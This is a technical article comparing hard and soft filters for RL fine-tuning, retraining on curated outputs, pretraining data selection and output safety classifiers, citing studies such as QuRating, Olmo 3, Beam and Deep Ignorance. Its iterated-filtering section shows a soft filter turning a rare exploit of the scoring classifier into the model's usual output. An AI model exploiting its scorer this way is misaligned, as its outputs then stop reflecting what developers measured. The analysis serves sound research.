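|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| Hard-filter target, a = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| Hard-filter target, a = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| Hard-filter target, a = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

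GRPO without a penalty made the first attempt much more reliable, but the base model had overtaken it by the 16th attempt. Many problems of medium difficulty became easy, while some hard ones became unsolvable within 256 attempts. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. With a = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable.

The last three rows have the same target and differ only in a, so they are good evidence that the choice of divergence affects diversity. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less clear. The GRPO run that lost the most diversity had no KL penalty, so its objective did nothing to preserve diversity. GRPO with β = 0.1 solved only three fewer problems in 256 attempts than the best run, and GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs did about as well as a = 0.9. The best run beat the base model by four problems out of 200. All the evidence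 comes from one task and one model.

None of the runs came close to the target, a model that is right on every attempt at any problem the base model can solve. The test problems were new to the models, so part of the shortfall is a failure to generalise.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to maximising the average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure. In a simple model with one adjustable number (a logit) per output, for example, ordinary gradient training raises a correct answer's logit at a rate proportional to the answer's current probability. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the first one's logit rises twice as fast, so its lead grows even though both earn the same reward. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability,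 which cancels this advantage.

### Filtering again after each round of training

A developer can filter the trained model's outputs and train on them again. Suppose training makes each model match its target exactly.

Two tilts of strength λ multiply each base probability by exp(λs) · exp(λs) = exp(2λs), so k tilts of strength λ equal one tilt of strength kλ. A hard filter with a fixed threshold has no effect the second time, because every output already passes. A percentile threshold rises as the model's scores rise, so keeping the top 10 per cent of each new model's outputs leaves the top 1 per cent of the original model's outputs after two rounds and the top 0.1 per cent after three.

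The table shows the effect of repeatedly applying either the top-10-per-cent filter or the tilt with λ = 1.755 to scores that are initially standard normal. The means and variances exclude the exploit, which is the same one-in-a-million reply as before, with a score of 6.

| Rounds | Hard: mean | Hard: variance | Hard: exploit | Soft: mean | Soft: variance | Soft: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
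| 1 | 1.755 | 0.17 | 0.001% | 1.755 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.10 | 0.01% | 3.51 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 3.37 | 0.07 | 0.1% | 5.27 | 1 | 98% |

The hard and soft filters produce the same mean score after one round. With further rounds, the soft filter keeps raising the mean by the same amount, while the hard filter's gains shrink. By the second round, the soft filter has also turned a rare exploit of the classifier into the model's usual output.

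Best-of-n also compounds when repeated. *BOND* (2024) points out that best-of-n from a best-of-n model equals best-of-n² from the original, so three rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-64. This saves computation because each round needs only four draws per output. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps using best-of-n and trains the model to produce good batches for it to select from. Such a model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones.

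Imperfect training can change these results greatly. Suppose a model can produce only normally distributed scores, and a developer fits it to the top 10 per cent each time. After one round, the mean and variance match those of the filtered outputs, but 12 per cent of the new model's outputs score below the threshold, and its upper tail is too thin. Each round multiplies the standard deviation by 0.41, so the variance goes to zero and the mean never passes 2.98. With perfect training, the mean would rise without limit. The tilt avoids this problem here because a tilted normal distribution is still normal.

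### Models retrained on their own selected outputs

People already select synthetic data in this way without intending to. Image generators often offer several versions of a picture, users publish the one they like, and later models train on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models the user as picking one of K outputs with probability proportional to exp(s), which is soft best-of-n with λ = 1. When K is large, t rounds of selection and perfect retraining give the tilt with λ = t, which is also the target of reinforcement learning with β = 1/t.

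The average of exp(s) provably rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and the variance goes to zero. If the original model can produce outputs with the highest score, only those outputs remain as the number of rounds goes to infinity. A single tilt has the same limit as λ goes to infinity.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, simulated users kept 2,500 based on a score, and the model trained on those. When the score was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted, the classes' shares of the generated images still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

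Some variance would disappear even without selection. A normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to n of its own samples loses on average 1/n of its variance, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how repeated rounds push the variance towards zero. With 2,500 samples per round, ten rounds would remove about 0.4 per cent of the variance. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that the variance takes an extremely large number of rounds to become negligible, while the quality and variety of generated images fall quickly.

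Mixing in real data slows or stops the collapse. When two-thirds of the training data were real, Ferbach and colleagues found that the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average score rose and then levelled off. Their theory explains why a mixture can be stable. Let c be the share of the training data selected from model outputs. Choosing one of K outputs makes any output at most K times as likely, so if the largest ratio of the model's density to that of the real data is R in one round, it is at most (1 − c) + cKR in the next. If cK is below 1, the ratio never exceeds (1 − c)/(1 − cK). With four candidates and a selected share of 10 per cent, no output becomes more than 1.5 times as likely as in the real data. For the one-third share in the experiment, the guarantee holds only if users choose between two candidates.

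*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) also finds that real data stabilises models that train on one another's outputs. However, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from people who selected images maliciously. The score may also change over time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies preferences that shift along with the model's outputs. In this setting the model risks drifting as well as losing diversity.

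Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, preserve some diversity without real data by choosing a score at random for each selection. If the first score applies with probability q, a round with large K multiplies the probability of x by

q · exp(s₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) · exp(s₂(x))/Z₂.

This averages two tilted distributions. Under the paper's assumptions, the model ends up producing outputs that are nearly the best on one score or the other. The share of outputs that are nearly the best on the first score approaches q when the best outputs on each score do poorly on the other.

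The CIFAR-10 experiment was repeated with each score favouring a different class. The entropy would be 2.30 if all ten classes were equally common. FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Scores, used equally often | Entropy of classes | Variance of image features | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 64.2 |
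| 5 | 1.69 | 0.80 | 35.9 |

Part of this gain follows from the design, since five scores reward five classes. Using the scores unequally worked badly. With two scores and q = 0.3, the entropy was only 0.04, whereas a 30–70 split between two classes would give 0.61.

Small groups of candidates could explain this. If a class has become rare, with share a, then a fraction of about Ka of the groups of K candidates contain an image of it. The score that favours the class applies in a fraction q of those groups, so the class's new share is about qKa, which is smaller than a unless qK is at least 1. With three candidates and a score that favours the class 30 per cent of the time, qK is 0.9, and the class would die out.

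### Combining several criteria

Most developers want outputs that meet several criteria, such as being helpful and safe. If a developer sets a separate threshold for each criterion, an output must pass all of them. If the developer instead filters on the sum of the scores, a high score on one criterion can compensate for a low score on another.

Suppose reply F has logits of 2 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, while reply G has 5 and −1. A threshold of 1 on each score accepts F and rejects G. Both replies have a sum of 4, so a hard filter or a tilt based on the sum treats them alike. Adding the scores therefore lets high helpfulness make up for low safety, whether the filter is hard or soft. A tilt based on the lower of the two scores would favour F by a factor of exp(3), or about 20.

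The scale matters here too. If the developer adds log-probabilities instead of logits, a tilt with λ = 1 favours F by a factor of 2.9. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so G's extra helpfulness adds almost nothing to its total and can't make up for its poor safety score.

The next table compares three rules for two independent standard normal scores. Both hard filters accept 10 per cent of outputs, and the tilt gives the same average scores as the filter on the sum.

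| Rule | Average of each score | Outputs with at least one score below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores at least 0.48 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Sum at least 1.81 | 1.24 | 10% |
| Tilt on the sum, λ = 1.24 | 1.24 | 20% |

Adding the scores gives a higher average on both criteria, but some outputs do poorly on one of them. This works well for style and concision, but it is a bad choice for helpfulness and safety if a single unsafe reply can do serious harm.

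Choosing between scores at random, as Falahati and colleagues do, is more permissive still, because an output can remain likely by scoring well on only one criterion. If F and G are the only replies and start out equally likely, using the two scores equally often keeps them equally likely after any number of rounds. The method is suitable for accommodating people's different tastes in images, but not for enforcing requirements that every output should meet.

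Setting a separate threshold for each criterion can reject most outputs. If three criteria each accept 10 per cent of outputs, together they accept 0.1 per cent when they are independent and 10 per cent when the same outputs pass all three. The order of filtering does not affect the result with fixed thresholds, but it can when each filter keeps a percentage of the outputs left by the previous one. For example, keeping the safest tenth of outputs and then the most helpful tenth of those can give a different set from filtering for helpfulness first.

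*STAR-1* required a perfect 10 for safety, for applying only the relevant rules, and for sound reasoning. Requiring an average of 9 instead would have let through an example rated 10, 10 and 7, even if the 7 was for safety.

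## Selecting and reweighting training data

A developer can always draw more outputs from a model, but a training corpus is finite. With a strong filter, hard or soft, the developer soon runs out of high-scoring documents and has to repeat them. Partly for this reason, developers of some recent language models combine the two filters, removing the lowest-scoring documents with a cutoff and weighting the rest so that the best appear more often.

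### How selection turns into repetition

Suppose a corpus has N tokens and the developer can afford to train on B tokens. The average number of times the model sees document x is then

passes(x) = (B/N) · Q(x)/P(x).

The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) therefore determines how many times each document is repeated in training. For the hard filter, the ratio is 1/α for every document that passes, so each is seen B/(αN) times. The table compares keeping the top 10 per cent of documents with the tilt that has the same average score. It assumes a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 5 trillion tokens of training and standard normal scores.

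| Document's place in the corpus | Passes, hard filter | Passes, soft filter (λ = 1.755) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0.1 |
| Just above the 90th percentile | 5 | 1.0 |
| 99th percentile | 5 | 6.4 |
| 99.9th percentile | 5 | 24 |
| Top one in a million | 5 | 450 |

The soft filter has the smaller KL divergence, but it repeats its favourite documents far more. A token picked at random from the training run comes from a document with 5 passes under the hard filter and, on average, 11 under the soft one. (This average is B/N times the chi-squared divergence plus 1.)

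If the only concern were a maximum number of passes, the hard filter would be the best choice, because it has the highest average score of any filter with a given largest density ratio. But a second pass through a document probably teaches the model less than the first. Suppose that after r passes, a further pass through a document is worth v · exp(−r/R), where v is the document's initial value and R sets how fast repetition loses its value. The total is highest when the last pass through every document used is worth the same amount, μ, which gives

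r = R · log(v/μ) if v is above μ, and 0 otherwise.

This schedule has a hard cutoff at v = μ, above which the number of passes rises gradually with value. With R = 2 and μ = 1, documents with values 1, 2 and 4 get 0, 1.4 and 2.8 passes. A larger training budget lowers μ, which admits lower-value documents. At μ = 0.5, the same documents get 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2 passes. The calculation treats documents as independent, but many real documents overlap in content.

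### Early filters: GPT-3 and DALL·E 2

OpenAI used a randomised filter on the web data for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. A classifier trained to distinguish a few trusted collections from raw web pages gave each page a score s between 0 and 1. OpenAI wanted to keep mostly high-scoring pages along with some that looked unlike the trusted collections. It therefore drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution that starts at zero, with index 9, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − s. The probability of keeping a page was (2 − s)^(−9), which is 100 per cent for a score of 1, 42 per cent for 0.9, 2.6 per cent for 0.5 and 0.2 per cent for 0.

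This is a soft filter that passes each page at most once. Its weights are a tilt with λ = 9 on the transformed score −log(2 − s).

In 2022, OpenAI used reweighting to correct a bias introduced by a hard filter. The company had filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator, and found that models trained on the filtered data produced fewer images of women. The filter had removed a larger share of the images that showed women than of other images. OpenAI trained another classifier to distinguish the filtered data from the unfiltered data, and used it to give more weight to the kinds of image that the filter had made too rare.

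Suppose half of the images show women and half show men, and the filter removes 20 per cent of the images of women and 5 per cent of the images of men. Women then appear in 45.7 per cent of the remaining images. Weighting the remaining images of women by 1/0.80 = 1.25 and those of men by 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 brings women's share back to 50 per cent. This restores the balance between the groups but not the variety lost within them, because the removed images still have zero weight and the remaining ones only count for more.

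### What a quality classifier selects

GPT-3's classifier is an example of what *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) calls classifier-based quality filtering. The developer chooses a small reference set of good text, trains a classifier to tell it from ordinary web text, and usually keeps the top-scoring share of the web text. The selected text often doesn't resemble the reference set, although many people assume it does. The difference between hard and soft filters explains why.

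Let r(x) be the probability of document x in the reference set divided by its probability on the web. If the classifier is perfect and trained on equal amounts of both, its logit is log r(x). A tilt on the logit with λ = 1 multiplies the web's probabilities by r(x), which gives exactly the reference distribution. This method is called importance sampling. The hard filter gives every document above the threshold the same weight instead. Here is an invented example with three kinds of text:

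| Kind of text | Share of the web | Share of the reference set | r | After the tilt | After keeping the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 40% | 0 |
| Explanations | 9% | 30% | 3.3 | 30% | 90% |
| Exam questions | 1% | 30% | 30 | 30% | 10% |

The hard filter drops ordinary prose, even though such prose makes up two-fifths of the reference set, because it makes up an even larger share of the web. A stricter filter that keeps the top 1 per cent would leave only exam questions. Tightening the filter removes more of what the reference set shares with the web.

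Nait Saada and colleagues observed this when they trained models with 350 million parameters on filtered web text, using five reference sets. With four of them, stricter filters generally gave higher accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy fell when the filter was too strict. They also measured how well each model predicted the reference set itself. These predictions improved at first and then got worse as the filter tightened, except when the reference set was ARC-Easy. With two of the sets, the strictest filters gave worse predictions than no filter.

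They then divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions of the top tenth and sharply worsened those of the bottom tenth. The bottom tenth most resembles ordinary web text, and predicting it less well did not hurt performance on the science questions. The filter therefore helps mainly by removing bad text, and much less by finding text like the reference set, which explains the paper's title.

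A comparison with importance sampling supports the same conclusion. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, importance sampling gave better predictions of that set, but the hard filter gave higher accuracy on ARC-Easy. When the reference set was ARC-Easy, importance sampling matched it more closely and also gave higher accuracy. The soft filter is thus a good choice when the reference set represents what the developer wants the model to do well, and less so when it is only a rough guide to quality. The comparison does not isolate the difference between hard and soft filtering, because importance sampling estimated its weights from clusters of similar documents rather than from the classifier.

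In the paper, a model trained on filtered web text scored 53.8 per cent, against 50.1 per cent for one trained directly on the "high-quality set". That set was also web text, filtered to the top 20 per cent by similarity to OpenOrca. The better model was trained on the top 1 per cent from a second round of filtering, which used the first round's output as its reference set. The experiment therefore shows that a strict filter beat a lenient one, but not that filtered web pages can beat carefully written text.

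The researchers also tested whether the classifier's score measures quality more generally. They argue that training on a cleaner dataset should help a model predict even a dirtier one. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they used the classifier's score to define clean and dirty. The second result suggests that the score tracks style and subject as much as quality.

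All of these experiments drew on a corpus of 32 trillion tokens and avoided repetition, so they show the effects of selection alone.

### Sampling against taking the top k

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared hard and soft selection in *QuRating*. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo which of two texts was better on each of four criteria, such as writing style or educational value, and collected 250,000 judgements per criterion. They trained a smaller model on these judgements to give any document a numerical score. They used the scores to make hard and soft selections of 30 billion tokens each from a corpus of 260 billion, and trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection.

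The hard filter took the k highest-scoring documents (the top k). The soft filter sampled documents without replacement, with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the document's score and the temperature τ is 1/λ. Because no document can be drawn twice, the selection approaches the top k as λ grows, rather than many copies of the highest-scoring document.

In the next table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. The task average is the mean score on ten tests. A model trained on randomly chosen documents had a perplexity of 8.96 and a task average of 44.9.

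| Criterion | Perplexity, top k | Perplexity, sampled (τ = 2) | Task average, top k | Task average, sampled (τ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 10.53 | 8.90 | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 10.56 | 8.91 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 10.59 | 8.91 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 11.54 | 8.93 | 43.9 | 46.0 |

Sampling gave much better perplexity than top-k selection for every criterion. On the tests, sampling was clearly better for two criteria, slightly better for one, and equal for educational value, the best of the four criteria. With educational value, the top-k model did better on reading comprehension (54.7 against 53.3), and the sampled model did better on common sense and world knowledge. The model trained on data sampled by educational value scored higher than one trained on randomly selected data on all ten tests, and roughly matched a model trained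 on 50 per cent more random data.

Wettig and colleagues also examined whose writing the filter keeps. They selected 10 per cent of a set of web pages on which people describe themselves, so a neutral filter would keep 10 per cent of each group's pages. Sampling by required expertise kept 22 per cent of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6 per cent of those by people who called themselves "mommy". Taking the top k made such imbalances far larger.

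*FIRE* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) came to the opposite conclusion about sampling. It combined the same four ratings. For each rating, it sorted the documents and used GPT-4o to estimate how often documents from each percentile band beat randomly chosen ones. This win rate became the document's new score on that criterion. It then added the four scores, giving more weight to ratings that were reliable and overlapped less with the others.

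Combining the ratings without first putting them on a common scale lowered the average test score by 3.3 points, to below that of a plain average of the ratings.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the 20 billion tokens with the highest combined rating from a corpus of 627 billion, averaged 50.0 on eight tests, compared with 47.5 for randomly chosen data and 48.1 for data chosen by the best single rating. Sampling the data instead of taking the top k lowered the scores. Among the sampling temperatures tried, the best was lower than QuRating's τ = 2.

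### Why the two studies disagree

Xu and colleagues attribute their result to a better score. They argue that a single rating tends to pick similar documents, so sampling is needed to restore variety, while the top k by a combined rating is already varied. As evidence, they plot the 1,000 top-rated documents from each method, and theirs are more spread out. Their explanation is plausible, but two simpler ones may account for much of the difference.

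The first is the choice of tests. *FIRE* uses only the eight reading and common-sense tests from *QuRating*, leaving out the two on world knowledge. If we average *QuRating*'s results for educational value over those eight alone, the tie becomes a small win for the top k, which scores 54.8 against 54.4 for sampling. Sampling still wins on the other three criteria. Neither average includes perplexity, where sampling had its clearest advantage.

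The second is the strength of the filters, which neither study held constant. Wettig and colleagues rescaled their ratings to a variance of 1. If the ratings are roughly normal, their two selections compare as follows:

| Selection of 30 billion tokens from 260 billion | Average rating | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Top k | 1.69 | 2.16 |
| Sampling, τ = 2 | 0.46 | About 0.1 |

The top-k selection is a very strict hard filter, and the sampling is a very mild soft one. Fewer than a quarter of the sampled documents would have made the top k. A hard filter as mild as the sampling would discard only the worst 27 per cent of documents and choose at random from the rest. The comparison did not include that filter, so the result supports mild selection over strict selection but does not show that a soft filter beats a hard one.

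The same temperature has an even weaker effect in *FIRE*. The combined rating is a weighted sum of four win rates, each between 0 and 1, and the squares of the weights sum to at most 1, so the rating lies between 0 and 2. The sampling formula divides this rating by τ directly. At τ = 2, the best possible document is therefore at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely to be drawn as the worst. In *QuRating*, a document two standard deviations above the mean was 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as one two standard deviations below it. Sampling at τ = 2 in *FIRE* was probably close to random selection, which would explain why selecting the top k did better and why lower temperatures helped.

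A fair test would compare sampling with a hard filter that selects data with the same average rating. Until someone runs that test, the two studies are better evidence about how strictly to select than about whether the filter should be hard or soft. They suggest that a more accurate score can allow stricter selection.

The benefit of selection also seems to shrink as training uses more of the corpus, although the two results below also differ in model size. Xu and colleagues gained 2.5 points over random data when they used 3 per cent of their corpus. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, about a third of the corpus, the gain was 1.6 points.

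### Repetition schedules: Olmo 3 and Beam

Large training runs can't avoid repeating data so easily. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models from the research institute Ai2. The first stage of training used a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. For web text, Ai2 replaced the usual flat cutoff with what it calls quality-aware upsampling, which divides the documents on each topic into 20 tiers by quality score and sets a number of repetitions for each tier.

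*Data Mixing*, a summary of that part of the work, describes the flat alternative as repeating the top 25 per cent of documents 4.5 times each and dropping the rest. The quality-aware curve rises continuously and reaches 7 repetitions for the best tier. The summary also gives about one repetition for low tiers and an average close to one, but these can't both be right. If every tier appeared at least once and the top tiers several times, the average would be well above one.

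Suppose such a curve has the same total as the flat cutoff, with 7 repetitions for the top tier and 31 per cent fewer for each tier than for the one above. The first six tiers then get 7, 4.8, 3.3, 2.3, 1.6 and 1.1 repetitions, and the other fourteen, or 70 per cent of the corpus, get less than one. Compared with the flat cutoff, the curve repeats the very best documents and those just below the cutoff more often, and those in the middle of the top quarter less often.

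Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, reports that results become "dramatically sensitive" to the mixture of data when training has to repeat some of it. Ai2 avoids part of the problem by using its strictest selection late in training. Olmo 3's second stage has only 100 billion tokens, which combine the best of the earlier data with material for particular tasks. Strict selection at this stage needs little repetition, since the top 1 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus would supply all 100 billion tokens.

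The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company Reflection's first open-weight model, gives the most detailed measurements. The model has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, 35 per cent of which came from English web text.

Reflection used a series of hard filters before it applied any weights. Removing near-duplicates cut the English web text from 101 to 47 trillion tokens. Simple rules, such as limits on document length, then cut it to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. To choose among rules, Reflection scored each one by dividing the rise in average quality by the share of tokens removed. A rule that removes documents at random scores zero on average.

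Mathematics, code and science went through separate filters, because rules designed for ordinary prose remove too much technical text. A standard set of these rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in each of the three web collections. The total removed would have been about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 per cent of the distinct text in the final mixture.

For English web text, Reflection then split the documents into 20 quality tiers of equal size in tokens. To decide how many tiers to keep and how often to repeat each one, it trained a series of smaller models, ranging from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. A small model trains on fewer tokens, so it would normally never need to repeat the good documents. Reflection therefore shrank each dataset in proportion, so that the small models repeated their data about as often as the full model would.

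To choose how many tiers to keep, the paper sampled uniformly from the top tiers and held the total number of training tokens fixed, so keeping fewer tiers meant repeating the data more. The final mixture uses nine tiers and makes about 1.5 passes over them on average. Filling the same budget would take 2.3 passes with six tiers and 4.5 with three.

The best number of tiers was three for the smallest models tested and six for the largest. Because Reflection kept repetition constant across sizes, the change can't simply be due to larger runs exhausting the good documents. Perhaps larger models learn more from one pass and so gain less from another, or make better use of varied text. Reflection chose nine tiers, or 45 per cent of the tokens, for the full model, which is an extrapolation because the best number in the tests never exceeded six.

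Reflection fixed the nine tiers and compared several schedules for repeating them. The best was an exponential taper capped at about 2 passes, with an average of about 1.5. Uniform sampling from the same tiers would need roughly 10 per cent more compute to predict the test text equally well. Reflection treats differences below 5 per cent as noise, so the gain is real by its own standard but not large. Picking the best of several schedules also tends to overstate its advantage somewhat.

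The final design is a hard filter followed by a soft one. One schedule that fits the published cap and average starts at 2 passes in the top tier and falls by 7.4 per cent with each tier, reaching 1.08 in the ninth. This taper is a tilt on the percentile with λ of about 1.5. Nearly all of the change to the corpus, measured by KL divergence, comes from the cutoff, which contributes log(1/0.45) = 0.80 nats, while the taper contributes 0.02.

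Improving the classifier helped more than improving the schedule. Reflection compared its own classifier with the one behind DCLM, a widely used open dataset. On a natural sample of web pages, Reflection's classifier ranked a page that its language-model judge would keep above one it would discard 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for DCLM's. Reflection's classifier had an advantage on this measure because it had learned from the same judge. With the same repetition schedule for both, Reflection's classifier gave 1.35 times the compute efficiency of DCLM's on general web text, a gain over three times as large as the one from the taper.

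### Weights for generated examples

When a language model writes the training data, the developer can generate more of it, so discarding some examples doesn't mean having to repeat the rest. *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* compares a binary filter with soft weights in this setting. The task was to train small text classifiers on 10, 25 or 50 real examples per class plus synthetic ones. A language model wrote three times as many candidates as needed, and the filter kept those closest in meaning to the real examples. The binary version weighted the kept candidates equally, while the soft version gave more weight to the closest ones.

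The baseline was SMOTE, a standard method that creates artificial examples by blending real ones. Results are in points of F1, a measure of classification accuracy that gives every class equal weight.

| Real examples per class | Gain over SMOTE, binary filter | Gain over SMOTE, soft weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.44 | 4.89 |
| 25 | 1.96 | 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| All | 2.39 | 2.61 |

The overall difference of 0.22 points was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), and it disappeared when real examples were plentiful. Most of the benefit came from the hard filter. As with Beam, the soft weights were applied after that filter, so the experiment measures what they add to it.

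The cut could also be too strict. In a related task, finding names of people and places in text, a filter that required candidates to pass two tests rejected every candidate in six of nine settings. A separate experiment added candidates in order of score. Using about half of them worked best, with a gain of 2.74 points over SMOTE, compared with 2.22 for using them all.

### Removing harmful documents

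Quality filters are a poor way to remove dangerous information, because a dangerous document can be well written. Reflection's tests for its quality classifier included good writing on taboo subjects, since a classifier that confuses quality with subject matter rejects good writing on taboo subjects and accepts bad writing on acceptable ones. Removing dangerous information requires a separate score with its own threshold.

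The best-known test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They filtered out text related to biological threats, in several stages to limit the computation, and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The models resisted learning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

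The cost of a threshold depends on where its mistakes fall. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents includes 10,000 dangerous ones and 20 million harmless ones about biology, and every harmless document that the filter removes is about biology. The error rates here are made up:

| Threshold | Dangerous documents left | Harmless documents removed | Share of the whole corpus | Share of harmless biology |
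|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% | 5% |
| Strict | 100 | 10 million | 1% | 50% |

The strict filter removes only 1 per cent of the corpus, and tests of unrelated abilities would probably show no damage. But it also removes half of the ordinary biology text, which matters to medical students and researchers. A developer choosing the threshold therefore needs to test the model on the subjects closest to the dangerous material as well as on distant ones.

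Using two filters in sequence and removing only the documents that both flag keeps more harmless documents but misses more dangerous ones. Suppose a quick search for suspicious terms flags 95 per cent of the dangerous documents, and a classifier then flags 95 per cent of those. The pipeline catches about 90 per cent of the dangerous documents, fewer than either filter would alone, but it removes a harmless document only when both filters wrongly flag it.

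Soft weights have the same trade-off. Giving the 10,000 dangerous documents a hundredth of their normal weight exposes the model to the equivalent of about 100 of them, as many as the strict threshold does. But harmless biology documents with the same scores get the same reduced weight.

Repeating high-quality documents increases the model's exposure to any dangerous ones that the filter missed. If the strict threshold leaves 100 dangerous documents and they are all well written, a schedule like Olmo 3's could show each of them to the model seven times. Reweighting by quality can also make a document common again after a soft filter has made it rare, but it can't bring back a document whose weight is zero.

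## Safety classifiers on model outputs

Companies that run language models often use a safety classifier to score each output before the user sees it. These filters are usually hard, because every output must meet the safety requirement. Even when the average safety score is high, one user in a million could still receive lethal medical advice. A soft filter can't enforce the requirement on every output, because it never removes a possible output entirely.

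*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit on soft filters when the score has an upper bound, λ is finite, and the base model's chance of scoring at least t is strictly between 0 and 1. The upper bound ensures that Z is finite and the tilt exists.

A strong tilt can make these failures very rare, but it also exaggerates score differences among the outputs that pass. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's outputs score 0.4, the rest score 0.6, and the requirement is a score of at least 0.5. A tilt with λ = 71 reduces the failures to one in a million. But the same tilt would make an output that scores 0.8 about 1.5 million times more likely relative to one that scores 0.6, so a rare output that the classifier overrates could become most of what the model produces. A hard filter at 0.5 removes all the failures and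 leaves the relative probabilities of the passing outputs unchanged.

Zhai and colleagues also tested image generators, setting the required score at the median for the base model's images. On one generator, a standard method that approximates the tilt raised the share of images meeting the requirement from 50 to 62.5 per cent, but a measure of variety fell from 0.71 to 0.25. Their own method, which uses a smooth version of the threshold and penalises similar images, reached 73.5 per cent with a variety of 0.59. More than a quarter of its images still scored too low, so guaranteeing the result of a hard filter requires checking the finished outputs.

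Another weakness of a tilt as a safety filter is that it only compares outputs for the same prompt. If every reply to a dangerous request is unsafe, the tilt still returns one of them. A hard filter rejects them all, so the system needs a fallback.

### Resampling or refusing

After rejecting an output, a system can draw another one or show a refusal. Resampling until an output passes gives the hard filter's distribution, P(x)/α. Refusing leaves every accepted output at its base probability, P(x), and moves the remaining probability, 1 − α, to the refusal message.

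Suppose the classifier rejects 2 per cent of replies to a question about cleaning products and 60 per cent of replies to a question about poisons for a crime novel. For each question, consider one acceptable reply with a base probability of 10 per cent.

| | Cleaning question | Poison question |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected replies | 2% | 60% |
| Probability of the acceptable reply, resampling | 10.2% | 25% |
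| Probability of the acceptable reply, refusing | 10% | 10% |
| Average draws per user, resampling | 1.02 | 2.5 |
| Users who see a refusal, refusing | 2% | 60% |

Resampling a rejected output and replacing it with a refusal message move the same share of probability, 1 − α. Resampling has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any method that removes the rejected outputs. The divergence for refusing is infinite if the base model never writes the refusal message itself.

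Refusing is safer than resampling when the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of the base model's replies to each question are harmful but the classifier accepts them. Resampling raises that share to 2.5 per cent for the poison question, while refusing leaves it at 1 per cent. Refusing makes no output more likely except the refusal, so expected harm cannot rise above the base model's unless the refusal itself does harm.

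A system can also resample a few times before it refuses. With at most three draws, 22 per cent of users who ask the poison question see a refusal, and each reply the classifier accepts, including harmful ones, becomes about twice as likely as under the base model. Refusals almost disappear for the cleaning question.

The same change in the threshold t affects the two questions very differently. Suppose the scores for each question are normally distributed with a variance of 1. Raising t by half a point increases the share of replies rejected from 2 to 6 per cent for the cleaning question and from 60 to 77 per cent for the poison question. If t were lowered until the filter rejected only 2 per cent of replies to the poison question, it would reject about one in 150,000 replies to the cleaning question.

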